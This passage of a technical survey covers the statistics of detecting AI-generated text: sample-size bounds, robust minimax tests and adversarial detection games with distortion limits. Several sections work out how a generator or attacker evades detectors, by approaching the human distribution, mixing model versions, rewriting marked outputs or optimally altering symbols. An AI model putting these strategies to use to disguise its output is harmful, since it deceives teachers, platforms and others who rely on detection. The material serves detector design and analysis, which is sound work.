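Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector has many outputs from the same source. A social media account, for instance, may have hundreds of posts, all by a person or all by a machine. They state that the number of independent outputs needed to reach an area under the ROC curve of a grows in proportion to (1/d²) ln(1/(1 − a)), where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of single human and machine outputs. This number is finite whenever d is above zero.

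The proof uses a counting rule. The probability that an output falls in some set of texts, E, is higher by d for generated outputs than for genuine ones. The detector counts how many of an account's n outputs fall in E and flags the account if the count is above the midpoint between the counts expected for genuine and generated outputs. The probability of each kind of error is then at most exp(−nd²/2).

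The last step of the proof wrongly assumes that the best detector always attains the upper limit on the area. In the toy case, its area is 0.695, but the upper limit is 0.755. The conclusion still holds if the proof uses the lower limit instead. The area is then at least 1 − exp(−nd²/2), so (2/d²) ln(1/(1 − a)) outputs are enough to reach an area of a. For d = 0.1 and an area of 0.99, this is about 920 outputs.

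Many cases need far fewer outputs. If one in ten texts that people write is of a certain kind, and the machine never produces that kind but otherwise writes as people do, then d is 0.1 and 38 outputs are enough for an area of 0.99. If the only difference is instead a feature that appears in 55% of generated outputs and 45% of genuine ones, d is still 0.1, but the detector needs about 270 outputs to reach the same area.

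Schnell finds no contradiction between the two results, because one describes what happens as the distributions move closer together and the other describes what a detector can gain from more evidence while they still differ. Messina's judge could use the extra evidence only if the organisers changed the game to let the judge compare a collection of replies from each party.

Sadasivan and colleagues doubt that detectors will often have such collections. A teacher can't easily ask a student to write several essays for one assignment, sentences in one document depend on one another, and a person may write some of a bot's posts. Mixing in human writing weakens the evidence quickly. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) models generated text in which a share α is human-like, and the effective distance in its bounds falls from d to (1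 − α)d. Since the counting rule needs outputs in proportion to 1/d², it needs four times as many when the text is half human-like and a hundred times as many when it is 90% human-like.

### Generators that weaken the sample-size result

The sample-size result assumes a fixed difference, independent outputs and a known set of texts for the detector to count. A generator can undermine the first two assumptions.

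If d is exactly zero, a thousand outputs from the generator have the same distribution as a thousand from the genuine source, so the detector still does no better than chance. Chakraborty and colleagues explicitly make an exception for this case, but they consider it unlikely in practice because human writers are so diverse that a model would have difficulty matching their distribution exactly.

A generator can also approach the human distribution over time. Suppose its first output is at a distance of 0.1 and the distance halves with each later output. The total variation distance (TV) between two whole sequences of independent outputs is at most the sum of the single distances, here 0.2. The area under the ROC curve therefore stays below 0.68, however many outputs the detector collects. If the generator improves more slowly, the detector gets more evidence. With a feature like the one at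 55% and 45%, and a distance that falls as 0.1 divided by the square root of the output's position, the area eventually approaches 1, but reaching 0.99 would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ outputs.

An evader who knows how many outputs the detector will see can plan for that number. Pinsker's inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) also applies to detection, bounds TV by √(KL/2). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that adds up over independent outputs. For a feature that appears in 50.5% of generated outputs and 49.5% of genuine ones, d is 0.01 and KL is about 0.0002 per output. Over 100 outputs, KL reaches 0.02, so TV is at most 0.1 and the area at most 0.595, the same cap as for a single output at a distance of 0.1.

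Dependence between outputs also reduces the evidence. A bot that posts the same text a hundred times has supplied only one sample. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to texts made of independent groups, such as the topics of a document, with dependence of strength ρ inside each group. At ρ = 0 the outputs are independent, and at ρ = 1 the earlier outputs completely determine the expected value of the next. The extension covers only weak dependence, because the proof requires ρ(c − 1)/c to be less than d/2 for groups of c outputs. With d = 0.1 and groups of five, ρ must be below 0.0625, and this limit is the same for a longer text made of similar groups.

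A simpler argument, which treats each group as one sample, gives a better result. The groups are independent, and each is at least as easy to classify as any single output in it, so about 920 groups are enough when d is 0.1, however strong the dependence within each group. The result depends on the number of independent groups, and a short essay on one topic may contain only one.

In *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities*, Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025) let each token (a word or word fragment) depend on all the tokens before it, instead of assuming independent groups. Their test decides which of two language models wrote a text by comparing how unlikely the text is under each. They prove that both error rates fall exponentially with the length of the text, N. The proof requires full knowledge of both models'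 probabilities and a minimum average KL divergence per token, ε₁, which rules out a perfect imitator by assumption.

Radvand and colleagues add that the errors still become exponentially small even if ε₁ shrinks towards zero as the text grows, for example in proportion to 1/√N. Their bound does not support this, because for small ε₁ its exponent is proportional to Nε₁², which stays constant when ε₁ falls as 1/√N. A sharper bound might justify the claim, but theirs shows the errors going to zero only if ε₁ shrinks more slowly than 1/√N.

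### How close generators come to human writing

The theorems don't establish how small TV is for actual generators. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced language models come closer to human text, and they offer two experiments as support. They first trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and it fell as the networks grew. They then tested four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Real text has too many possible sequences to estimate TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. The estimated TV again fell as the models grew.

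The second experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because replacing words with group labels can hide differences between two sources but cannot create them. Apart from sampling error, the estimates are therefore lower bounds on the true TV, which can stay large even as the estimates fall.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* goes further and describes detection as temporary, working only until models approximate human writing well enough. It acknowledges research on structural features that keep language models from capturing the full distribution, but predicts that better designs will narrow the gap. This is a forecast about engineering and does not follow from the TV formula. For now, the gap remains detectable in at least some fields. The detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026) caught more than 75% of generated passages in maths-heavy scientific writing, regardless of how much of the passage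 was mathematics, and did well even on text from frontier models.

It also matters whose writing a generator has to match. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human prose, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write differently. He replaces the pair P and G with two families of distributions and asks how close some plausible human distribution can come to some plausible AI distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that a detector's designer can query AI systems and study their output but, in a one-off check, has no sample of the particular student's earlier writing.

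An imitator may therefore need to copy only one group of writers. Suppose 5% of students write in a distinctive style and a generator reproduces that style perfectly. A detector could flag every essay in that style and nothing else, catching every generated essay with an average false positive rate of 5%. All of its false accusations would fall on that one group. If the school instead requires a false positive rate of at most 5% within every group, the detector can catch at most 5% of the generated essays.

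## Guarantees when the generator's distribution is bounded

A detector can guarantee better-than-chance performance only if its model excludes perfect imitators. Robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when their assumptions are somewhat wrong, excludes them by bounding each source's distribution. Such methods are needed in practice because a standard test may lose performance rapidly when the true distributions differ only moderately from the assumed ones, as Levy notes in *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007).

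The designer starts with a nominal distribution for each source, a best guess at its usual behaviour, and lets the true distribution differ from it by a limited amount. The distributions within this limit form the source's uncertainty set. For the generated source, this is the generator's feasible set. The genuine source also needs an uncertainty set because nobody knows exactly how people write.

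### The least favourable pair

Suppose a detector looks only for a marker, such as a favourite turn of phrase, which appears in 20% of genuine items and 80% of generated ones. If it flags every item with the marker, it has a false positive rate of 20% and misses 20% of generated items. Now let a fraction ε of each source's items be arbitrary. The genuine source looks most like the generated one if all its arbitrary items contain the marker, and the generated source looks most genuine if none of its arbitrary items do. The marker rates are then

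genuine: 0.2(1 − ε) + ε = 0.2 + 0.8ε

generated: 0.8(1 − ε) = 0.8 − 0.8ε

These are the least favourable distributions. At ε = 0.1 the rates are 0.28 and 0.72, so each error occurs 28% of the time instead of 20%.

To see why this pair settles the matter, write P* and G* for the least favourable distributions and φ* for the likelihood ratio test between them. Let C(φ; P, G) be the cost of a rule φ, such as the sum of its two error rates. The test and the pair form a saddle point if, for every rule φ and every allowed P and G,

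C(φ*; P, G) ≤ C(φ*; P*, G*) ≤ C(φ; P*, G*).

The left-hand inequality means the test does at least as well against any other allowed pair. In the example, no allowed genuine source shows the marker more than 28% of the time and no allowed generated source shows it less than 72% of the time, so the test's errors sum to at most 0.56. The right-hand inequality means no other rule does better against the least favourable pair, so no detector can guarantee a sum below 0.56. Fauß and colleagues describe this condition as necessary and sufficient for a minimax test. They add that such a test is no more complex than one for two known distributions.

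### Three kinds of uncertainty set

The marker example uses the oldest kind of set, known as ε-contamination. It contains every distribution of the form

P = (1 − ε)P° + εH

where P° is the nominal distribution and H can be any distribution at all. This suits a source that usually behaves as expected but occasionally produces something quite different, or a data set with some wrong labels. Fauß and Zoubir think it can be too optimistic and too pessimistic at once. It assumes that the uncontaminated outputs follow the nominal distribution exactly, yet it makes the detector prepare for every conceivable outlier.

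A density band puts a floor and a ceiling on the probability of each output:

p′(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ p″(x)

Kassam introduced this model in 1981, in *Robust hypothesis testing for bounded classes of probability densities*, extending earlier results on contamination. A band is a contamination set with restricted outliers. If the floors add up to 0.9, the remaining 0.1 of probability can go wherever the ceilings leave room. Fauß and colleagues recommend bands partly because a designer can easily see which distributions a band includes and can tighten it where more is known. But a whole band is harder to estimate from data than a single number.

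A divergence ball contains every distribution within a distance ζ of the nominal one:

D(P‖P°) = sum over x of P°(x) f(P(x)/P°(x)) ≤ ζ

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The function f(t) = t ln t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation distance. A ball is a suitable model for a source whose outputs all differ slightly from what the designer expected, such as a language model after an update that shifts many word frequencies a little.

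All three kinds of set can produce the same worst case. In the marker example, the least favourable rates are 0.28 and 0.72 for a contamination of 10%, for a band from 0.9 to 1.4 times the nominal probabilities, and for KL balls with a radius of about 0.018. However, a contamination set can include sources that produce outputs with zero probability under the nominal distribution, while a KL ball excludes all such sources because their divergence would be infinite.

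### Huber's clipped test

The likelihood ratio test multiplies the ratios of all the outputs it sees, so one extreme ratio can outweigh everything else. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, held that a small minority of observations should never override the majority. He replaced each ratio with

max(c′, min(c″, G°(x)/P°(x)))

which raises ratios below c′ to c′ and lowers ratios above c″ to c″. He proved that this clipped test is minimax for two kinds of set, contaminated fractions and total variation balls.

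The table adds a third kind of post to the marker example. Posts of this kind contain a phrase that chatbots sometimes leave in their replies and people hardly ever write.

| | Plain post | Post with marker | Post with leftover phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine source, P° | 0.800 | 0.199 | 0.001 |
| Generated source, G° | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Ordinary ratio | 0.25 | 3.52 | 100 |
| Clipped ratio at ε = 0.01 | 0.26 | 3.52 | 9.0 |

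Suppose an account has three plain posts and one that contains the phrase. The ordinary product is 100 × 0.25³, or about 1.56, so a test with a threshold of 1 flags the account because of one post. The clipped product is about 0.16, so the account passes.

The uncertainty sets determine the clipping points. If 1% of genuine posts may be anything, all of that 1% could contain the phrase, perhaps because people are quoting chatbots. The phrase could then appear in 1.1% of genuine posts instead of 0.1%, and evidence that seemed to favour the generator by 100 to 1 would favour it by only 9 to 1. Huber added that the minority of observations that don't fit the model might also be a prime source of information for improving it, so a designer should still look at the posts that the test discounts.

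Density bands can lead the test to discount strong evidence less, because they limit how common outliers can be. They can also lead it to ignore weak evidence. Fauß and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions whose means are −2 and 2 and whose variance is 4, with a band from 0.7 to 3 times each density. The minimax ratio is then exactly 1 throughout an interval around zero. Under the least favourable distribution, the detector's false positive rate is about 12.5% if it never flags observations in that interval and about 50.7% if it always does. To reach any rate in between, it has to randomise.

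### One worst case for every sample size

If the pair found for one output satisfies Huber's condition, known as stochastic dominance, a detector that multiplies the ratios G*(x)/P*(x) over any number of outputs also errs most often under that pair. The condition requires that, for every threshold t, the ratio exceeds t at least as often under P* as under any other allowed genuine source, and is at or below t at least as often under G* as under any other allowed generated source.

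In the marker example, a detector that sees 11 items from one source and goes by the majority is wrong about 1.2% of the time under the nominal distributions. With ε = 0.1, its worst-case error is about 5.8%.

Fauß and colleagues point out that the items need not be independent. The guarantee holds as long as each item's distribution, given the items before it, stays in the uncertainty set. A generator therefore gains nothing by changing its style from one post to the next, provided each change stays within the limit. Exact repetition does not stay within the limit, because every source in the set must show the marker at least 72% of the time, and a copy of a post without the marker is certain to lack it.

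In 1973, Huber and Volker Strassen found a general condition for the existence of such a pair. For each event A, let v(A) be the highest probability that any distribution in an uncertainty set gives to A. The set must contain every distribution that respects all these ceilings, and the ceilings must satisfy

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

A function v with this property is called a 2-alternating capacity. If both sets meet this condition, then under some technical assumptions a single pair of distributions is least favourable for all thresholds and sample sizes. Contaminated fractions, density bands and total variation balls all meet it. Fauß and colleagues describe the condition as sufficient and, in a certain sense, also necessary.

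A set of distributions defined only by a limit on an average may contain no pair that satisfies stochastic dominance. Magesh, Sun and colleagues (2022) prove this for an example in *Robust Multi-Hypothesis Testing with Moment-Constrained Uncertainty Sets*, where each output has a score of 0, 1 or 2. The genuine source produces these scores with probabilities 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, and the generated source may have any distribution with an average of at least 0.9. No pair satisfies stochastic dominance because the generated source that is hardest to detect depends on how the errors are weighted. When misses and false positives count equally, that source has probabilities 0.425, 0.25 and 0.325. When a miss counts 5% more, a source with probabilities 0.43, 0.24 and 0.33 is harder to detect. A minimax test still exists for each weighting, but the designer has to derive a new one when the weighting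 changes.

The theory also becomes much weaker with more than two hypotheses, as when a detector must sort texts into human, generated and mixed. Making human and mixed texts as similar as possible can make human and generated texts easier to separate, so no single choice of distributions is worst for every comparison. Fauß and colleagues conclude that no equivalent of the two-hypothesis test exists for useful uncertainty sets when the sample size is fixed.

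Huber's test also assumes one nominal distribution for each source, although human writing comes in many varieties. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, extend the test to families of distributions when a fraction ε of the data may be arbitrarily corrupted. Their test controls false positives even if the detector checks an account after every post and stops at any time.

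### Divergence balls and large samples

KL balls have no least favourable pair that works for all thresholds and sample sizes. A pair does exist for one output and one threshold, and Fauß and colleagues show that it is also the least favourable pair of some density band. In one of their examples, KL balls with radii of about 0.0136 and 0.0242 correspond to a band from 0.75 to 1.2 times the nominal densities. The test for that band has a guarantee at every sample size, but for the distributions in the band, which are not the same as those in the balls.

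Another approach is to ask only how fast errors fall as the sample grows. Gül (2026), in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test*, measures the similarity of two distributions by

D_u(P, G) = sum over x of G(x)ᵘ P(x)¹⁻ᵘ, with u between 0 and 1.

This equals 1 for identical distributions. When there are many independent outputs, each extra output multiplies the error of the best test by roughly D, the smallest value of D_u over u. In the marker example, D is 0.80 for the nominal distributions and 0.898 for the least favourable ones at ε = 0.1, so in the long run the detector needs about twice as many outputs in the least favourable case for the same reduction in error.

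Gül looks for the pair that maximises D. He uses Sion's theorem to show that the order of maximising over pairs and minimising over u does not matter. He then derives the least favourable densities for KL balls and two related kinds of divergence ball, up to constants found by solving a system of equations numerically. In his examples, the resulting tests pull all likelihood ratios towards 1 and flatten the extremes, somewhat like a smoothed version of Huber's test. He also shows that the test for KL balls that Dabak and Johnson proposed in 1994 is not minimax in this asymptotic sense when the designer fixes one error rate and minimises the other.

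A companion paper, *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026), connects this approach to Huber's. A pair that is least favourable for every finite sample also solves the asymptotic problem. When the asymptotic solution is unique, a designer can therefore calculate it and then check whether it works for finite samples, instead of guessing the form of the answer and verifying it, as Huber and Kassam had to.

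For KL balls, though, the guarantee covers only the rate at which errors fall as the number of posts grows, so it doesn't bound the error for an account with 20 posts. Fauß and colleagues warn that treating "asymptotically optimal" as "close to optimal" creates a false and potentially dangerous sense of security.

### Breakdown

As ε grows in the marker example, the least favourable rates approach each other, and at ε = 0.375 both equal 0.5. The two uncertainty sets then share a distribution, so no detector is guaranteed to do better than chance. Fauß and colleagues compare this to the breakdown point of an estimator, the share of bad data beyond which its errors have no limit.

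The imitation argument applies again, in a stronger form. The generator now only has to match one of the distributions that the designer accepts as possibly genuine, rather than the actual genuine source.

When the same fraction of each source may be arbitrary, a simple formula gives the breakdown point. The uncontaminated parts differ by (1 − ε)TV, where TV is the distance between the nominal distributions, and the arbitrary parts can cover a difference of at most ε. The sets therefore meet at

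ε = TV/(1 + TV).

For the marker, TV is 0.6, so the formula gives a breakdown point of 37.5%. Fauß and colleagues report a breakdown point of about 28% for two normal distributions with means of −2 and 0 and variances of 4 and 16. Their TV is 0.39, for which the formula also gives about 28%. Even sources with no overlap break down at 50%. The breakdown point depends only on the uncertainty sets, so raising it requires a more distinctive marker rather than a better rule.

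Magesh and colleagues assume the radius is small enough that the sets do not overlap, because the problem is otherwise ill-defined. The assumption is reasonable for a theorem, but a generator built to evade detection need not satisfy it.

### Sets that are too large

A set can be too large long before breakdown. Fauß and colleagues call the resulting loss of ordinary performance over-robustification.

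The three kinds of post show how severe the loss can be for a detector that judges single posts and may flag at most 0.1% of genuine ones. If it is designed for the nominal distributions, it flags every post with the leftover phrase and catches 10% of generated posts. If it is designed for ε = 0.01, it must allow for the phrase appearing in 1.1% of genuine posts, so it can flag posts with the phrase only about 9% of the time. It then catches 0.9% of generated posts when the nominal distributions hold. At ε = 0.1, the clipped test treats the phrase and the marker as equally strong evidence, and the detector catches only 0.3%.

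The loss occurs because a fraction ε of genuine outputs may be anything, so all of them may be the output that the detector is most likely to flag. Any detector that always flags some particular output therefore has a worst-case false positive rate of at least ε. With 1% contamination, a school that tests single essays cannot guarantee fewer than one false accusation in a thousand unless its detector leaves even the most suspicious essays mostly unflagged.

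If the contamination is real, a detector that ignores it and always flags the phrase would have a false positive rate of up to 1.1%, eleven times its limit. The value of ε should therefore be based on evidence about how much the sources vary, such as how often people quote chatbots. Fauß and colleagues also suggest that the sets are probably too large if the decision often depends on the detector's own random draw.

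### The charge of pessimism

Fauß and colleagues argue that worst cases in detection can look quite ordinary, in response to critics who often object that the worst case never happens. In their contamination example, the most damaging outliers lie in the same range as the clean data and resemble outputs from the opposite source, as readings from a faulty sensor might. They add that a minimax detector should perform adequately across the whole set of possible distributions, and compare it to a smoke detector that must work for years in a dusty basement, where its sensitivity in a laboratory is irrelevant.

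This answer is more convincing for the generated source than for the genuine one. The least favourable distribution describes a generator that imitates genuine outputs, which a generator trying to pass has good reason to do, but people have little reason to imitate machines. If the designer knew that exactly 20% of genuine items contained the marker, the detector would break down only at ε = 0.75. For total variation balls, Gül's companion paper allows a different radius for each source, while Huber's solution used the same radius for both. A designer with large samples of human writing could therefore choose a small radius for the genuine source and a larger one for the generator, but a one-off check on a single student provides no such sample.

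The minimax approach is also needlessly pessimistic when the detector could estimate the unknowns from data. Fauß and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that minimax detectors are likely to do better than adaptive ones when adapting would mean estimating whole distributions instead of a few parameters. The marker rate is a single parameter. Suppose a new version of the generator uses the marker in only 5% of its outputs. An uncertainty set that contains the old version, the new one and all mixtures of them includes a marker rate of 20%, the same as in human writing, so a minimax detector can guarantee only chance performance. With 1,000 labelled outputs from the new version, an adaptive detector could estimate its rate to within about 1.4 percentage points and treat the marker as a sign of human writing. Given enough posts from one account, it could then identify the source reliably.

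The estimate fails against a user who reacts to it. If the user takes one output in five from the old version and the rest from the new one, the marker appears in exactly 20% of the outputs and gives the detector no information.

A set with ε = 0.1 may well be too optimistic against deliberate evasion, because it assumes that only one item in ten deviates from the expected distribution. A user who asks for a rewrite whenever the marker appears can change far more items than that, and needs to remove the marker from only three-quarters of the marked items to match the genuine rate. Messina's quality conditions allow this if the rewritten items are equally good. Robust statistics provides a way to calculate the guarantee for any uncertainty set, but no reason to believe that a generator will stay inside one.

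## Guarantees when an attacker may alter a signal only so far

An attacker has a reason to stay within a limited set of signals if the original is worth keeping. For example, someone who wants to hide which camera took a photograph still needs it to show the same scene. In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) express this as a limit on the average change per symbol and calculate how strict the limit must be for detection to stay reliable.

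### The source identification game

A genuine source and another source each emit sequences of n symbols from the same finite alphabet. Both are memoryless: each symbol is drawn independently with fixed probabilities. P(a) is the probability of symbol a under the genuine source, and G(a) is its probability under the other source. The detector receives one sequence and decides whether it is genuine.

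The attacker takes the generator's place in this game. They start from a sequence of n symbols drawn from the other source, see all of it, and may change symbols before it reaches the detector. Changing symbol i into symbol j adds distortion d(i, j), and leaving a symbol alone adds none. The total distortion may not exceed nL, so L limits the average distortion per symbol. Genuine sequences reach the detector unaltered.

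The detector's rule may depend only on how often each symbol occurs, not on their order. Its false positive rate may not exceed 2^(−λn), where the designer chooses λ > 0. With λ = 0.01, this limit halves with every 100 extra symbols. The detector tries to minimise the probability of missing an altered sequence and the attacker tries to maximise it, so the game is zero-sum.

### A test that is best against every attack

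Let F be the symbol frequencies in the sequence that the detector receives, and let k be the number of symbols in the alphabet. The best test measures the KL divergence of F from P,

D(F‖P) = sum over a of F(a) log₂(F(a)/P(a)),

and accepts the sequence as genuine if

D(F‖P) < λ − k log₂(n + 1)/n.

The last term is a correction that shrinks to zero as sequences grow.

The proof that no other rule does better relies on counting sequences with the same frequencies. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) gives the proof for a more general game. The genuine source produces the frequencies F with probability at least 2^(−nD)/(n + 1)ᵏ, where D = D(F‖P). A permitted rule can flag F only if this probability is at most 2^(−λn), which requires D to be at least λ − k log₂(n + 1)/n. The test above flags every such F, so an altered sequence that passes the test would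 have passed every other permitted rule too.

The test's false positive rate can exceed the limit by a factor of up to (n + 1)²ᵏ. This factor grows much more slowly than 2^(λn), so the rate still falls at the required exponential speed for large n.

A strategy that is best whatever the opponent does is called dominant. Neither rule was dominant in the two-rule game, so the detector had to randomise. Here the detector has a dominant strategy and does not need to randomise. It also does not need to know the other source, because G does not appear in the test.

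The attacker can predict the test and respond to it. Let S(i, j) be the share of positions at which symbol i becomes symbol j. Summing S(i, j) over j must give the original frequency of i, and summing over i gives the new frequency of j. The average distortion, the sum of S(i, j)d(i, j) over all i and j, may not exceed L. Among the tables S that satisfy these conditions, the attacker chooses the one that brings the new frequencies closest to P in KL divergence. If the result still fails the test, so would every other permitted alteration.

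### The security margin

Barni and Tondi count the detector as successful if both error rates fall exponentially as n grows, however slowly. This lets the designer choose a very small λ, and as λ approaches zero, the range of accepted frequencies shrinks towards P itself. The question is then whether the attacker can afford to turn the frequencies G into P. The lowest average cost of doing so is

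EMD(G, P) = min over S of [ sum over i and j of S(i, j) d(i, j) ],

where S ranges over all tables with original frequencies G and new frequencies P. This is the earth mover distance. If G and P are two ways of piling up the same amount of earth, it is the least work that turns one pile into the other.

If L is below this distance, the attacker cannot make the frequencies of a typical sequence match P, so the designer can choose λ small enough for the test to reject even the frequencies closest to P that the attacker can reach. If L equals or exceeds the distance, no positive λ works. Barni and Tondi therefore call the earth mover distance the security margin of the two sources.

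Suppose ones make up half of the genuine symbols and 30% of the other source's, and each changed symbol costs 1. The attacker has to turn zeros into ones at 20% of the positions, and changing any ones into zeros would only add to the cost. The margin is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. (Whenever every change costs 1, the earth mover distance equals the total variation distance between single symbols.)

Suppose a detector flags any 1,000-symbol sequence with fewer than 450 ones. It flags about 0.07% of genuine sequences. With L = 0.1, the attacker may change up to 100 symbols, which can raise a typical non-genuine sequence from 300 ones to 400, and the detector misses fewer than 0.1% of the altered sequences. With L = 0.2, the attacker can reach 500 ones, and the detector misses more than 99.9% of them.

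When L is below the margin, the detector makes fewer errors on longer sequences. With L = 0.15 and the best threshold, both error rates are about 5% for 1,000 symbols and less than one in a million for 10,000. The detector needs more symbols as L approaches the margin. With L = 0.19, it needs nearly 90,000 to get both error rates below 0.1%. When L is at or above the margin, longer sequences do not make detection reliable, because any rule whose false positive rate falls exponentially with length must accept sequences with about half ones, and the attacker can turn almost every long sequence into one of these.

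Random noise of the same size does far less damage. If a channel flips each symbol with probability 0.2, the share of ones rises only from 30% to 38%, because the channel also turns some ones into zeros. Barni and Tondi use a similar comparison to distinguish security, which concerns a deliberate opponent, from robustness to noise.

Above the margin, looking at the order of the symbols would not help the detector. Suppose the attacker turns each zero into a one with probability 2/7, independently. The resulting symbols are independent, and each is a one with probability 1/2, as in the genuine source. This changes an average of 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2 of the symbols. For any L above 0.2, almost every long sequence stays within the limit, so no detector does noticeably better than chance. Below the margin, symbol frequencies are enough for reliable detection. Restricting the detector to frequency tests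 therefore does not change the margin for memoryless sources.

This attack needs randomness. The other source has only about 2^(0.88n) typical sequences, while the genuine source can produce all 2ⁿ. An attacker with a fixed rule for changing symbols would turn those typical sequences into at most that many new ones, and a detector built for that rule could in principle recognise them.

### Other costs and a maximum-change limit

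The margin depends on how the model measures changes. Suppose the symbols are three levels of brightness, with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the genuine source and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the other. If every change counts as 1, the margin is 0.3. If a change counts as the number of levels moved, the margin is 0.6, since the attacker could lower 30% of the symbols by two levels each.

For continuous signals, when distortion is measured by squared error, the margin between two normal distributions is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations. Two normal sources with means of −2 and 2 and equal variance have a margin of 16, because the attacker must shift every value by 4.

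A limit on the average change allows a few very large changes, which may be easy to see in an image, so Barni and Tondi also solve a version in which no symbol may change by more than L. The attacker's best plan is to match the symbols in order, the lowest levels of one source with the lowest of the other. In the brightness example, all level 2 symbols drop to level 1, and three-fifths of level 3 symbols drop to level 2. The average change is again 0.6, but no symbol moves more than one level. The margin is the largest shift in this matching, here one level, and the detector can distinguish the sources reliably only if L is smaller than the margin.

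### Sources known only from samples

A detector rarely knows P exactly. In the training-data version of the game, both players know the genuine source only through samples. The detector has a training sequence of N symbols with frequencies T. It pools the training sequence with the test sequence, calculates the combined frequencies R, and flags the test sequence if

D(F‖R) + (N/n) D(T‖R)

is too large. The limit on false positives must hold for every possible genuine source. Barni and Tondi prove that this test is again dominant among rules based on symbol frequencies.

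For the same λ, the test has to accept a wider range of frequencies than if P were known, because a difference between the two sequences may come from chance variation in the training sample, and this favours the attacker. But the margin stays the same as long as the training sequence grows in proportion to n, so the detector can still eventually tell the sources apart whenever L is below EMD(G, P). This holds even if the attacker and the detector have different training samples. Not knowing P exactly only makes the error rates fall more slowly.

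### Attackers who also alter genuine sequences

Some attackers want false positives as well as misses. For example, a forger might remove one camera's traces from an image and insert another's. In *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) model an attacker who can alter genuine sequences by an average of up to Δ₀ per symbol and sequences from the other source by an average of up to Δ₁.

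The detector can distinguish the sources if no set of frequencies is within an earth mover distance of Δ₀ from P and also within Δ₁ from G. If the cost is a metric, so that changing a symbol directly never costs more than going through an intermediate one, this condition becomes

EMD(G, P) > Δ₀ + Δ₁.

In the binary example, limits of 0.1 on each side let the attacker defeat the detector by bringing both sources to 40% ones.

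Squared error is not a metric, so the simple sum can be misleading. If one source always emits 0 and the other always emits 4, the squared-error margin is 16. An attacker who can alter both sources can change every symbol to 2, with a squared error of only 4 on each side, or 8 in total.

Allowing the detector to abstain can help it withstand more tampering. Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, study an adversary who may replace a fraction ε of the symbols from either source. Abstaining counts as an error only when no adversary is present. Their formulas imply that all the error rates can fall exponentially whenever ε is below the total variation distance between the sources, here 0.2. Without abstention, ε would have to be below 0.1. At ε = 0.15, the attacker can reduce the share of ones in a genuine sequence from 50% to 35%, which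 is still far enough from the other source's 30% that the detector won't mistake the sequence's source. However, such an attacker can force the detector to abstain nearly every time.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) attributes the detector's dominant strategy in the original game to the ceiling on false positives and to an attacker who leaves genuine sequences alone. Only the ceiling seems to matter, since Tondi and colleagues find a dominant test even when the attacker alters both sources, provided the ceiling holds under the worst alteration of genuine sequences. If the detector minimises a weighted sum of false-positive and false-negative errors, its best rule depends on the attack, but the condition for distinguishing the sources stays the same.

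They also find an attack that is dominant in the long run and requires no knowledge of either source. The attacker lists the permitted combinations of changes, such as "180 zeros to ones and 20 ones to zeros", picks one at random, and then picks random positions for the changes. The number of combinations grows only polynomially with n, so choosing at random doesn't alter the exponential rate of the errors. At realistic lengths, however, it can make the attack much less successful. With 1,000 binary symbols and L = 0.25, the random choice gets past the 450-ones rule only about 8% of the time, while an attacker who only adds ones almost always succeeds.

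Pan, Li and Tan (2022), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*, extend this line of work to more than two sources and to a detector that keeps drawing symbols until it is confident. They limit how far the attacker can move each source's distribution, which in effect gives every source an uncertainty set. They assume this limit is small enough that the attacker cannot make the sources identical, and under that assumption they show how quickly a detector can decide.

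### Dependence between symbols and short sequences

Real signals are rarely memoryless. If someone shuffles the letters of an English page at random, the letter frequencies stay the same, so a frequency test cannot tell the shuffled page from the original, though a reader easily could. Frequencies of pairs or longer groups of symbols would capture some of this structure. Tondi and colleagues expect their results to extend to these frequencies, but they leave sources with memory, such as Markov sources, to future work.

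Even when the sources are memoryless, an attack can create dependence between symbols that a frequency test ignores. For example, an attacker who makes all the changes at the start of a sequence leaves a long run of ones there. Barni and Tondi acknowledge that symbol frequencies no longer contain all the evidence once the sequence has been altered, and they explicitly assume that the detector uses only those frequencies. A detector that also checked the order of the symbols could catch the attacker in the example, but not one who spreads the changes at random.

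The formulas also need long sequences. For a binary alphabet and λ = 0.01, the correction term in the test exceeds λ until n reaches about 2,200, so the test as written flags every shorter sequence. The 450-ones rule works well at 1,000 symbols, with error rates calculated directly instead of taken from the general bound. The margin gives no error rate for any particular length.

### A distortion limit and a quality floor

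A distortion limit requires the attacker to stay close to the original signal. Suppose a model has written a 200-word reply and the attacker may change up to 20 words. At least 180 of the original words remain, along with any evidence of the reply's source that they contain. Messina's quality threshold τ, by contrast, lets the generator replace the reply with a completely different one that meets the quality conditions.

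We can compare the two kinds of limit using the same formula. If each whole reply is one symbol, and changing a reply counts as zero distance whenever the new reply scores at least τ, then the earth mover distance from the machine's distribution to the distribution of acceptable human replies is zero. A quality floor therefore gives a security margin of zero, with or without the gap condition, which is another form of the imitation argument.

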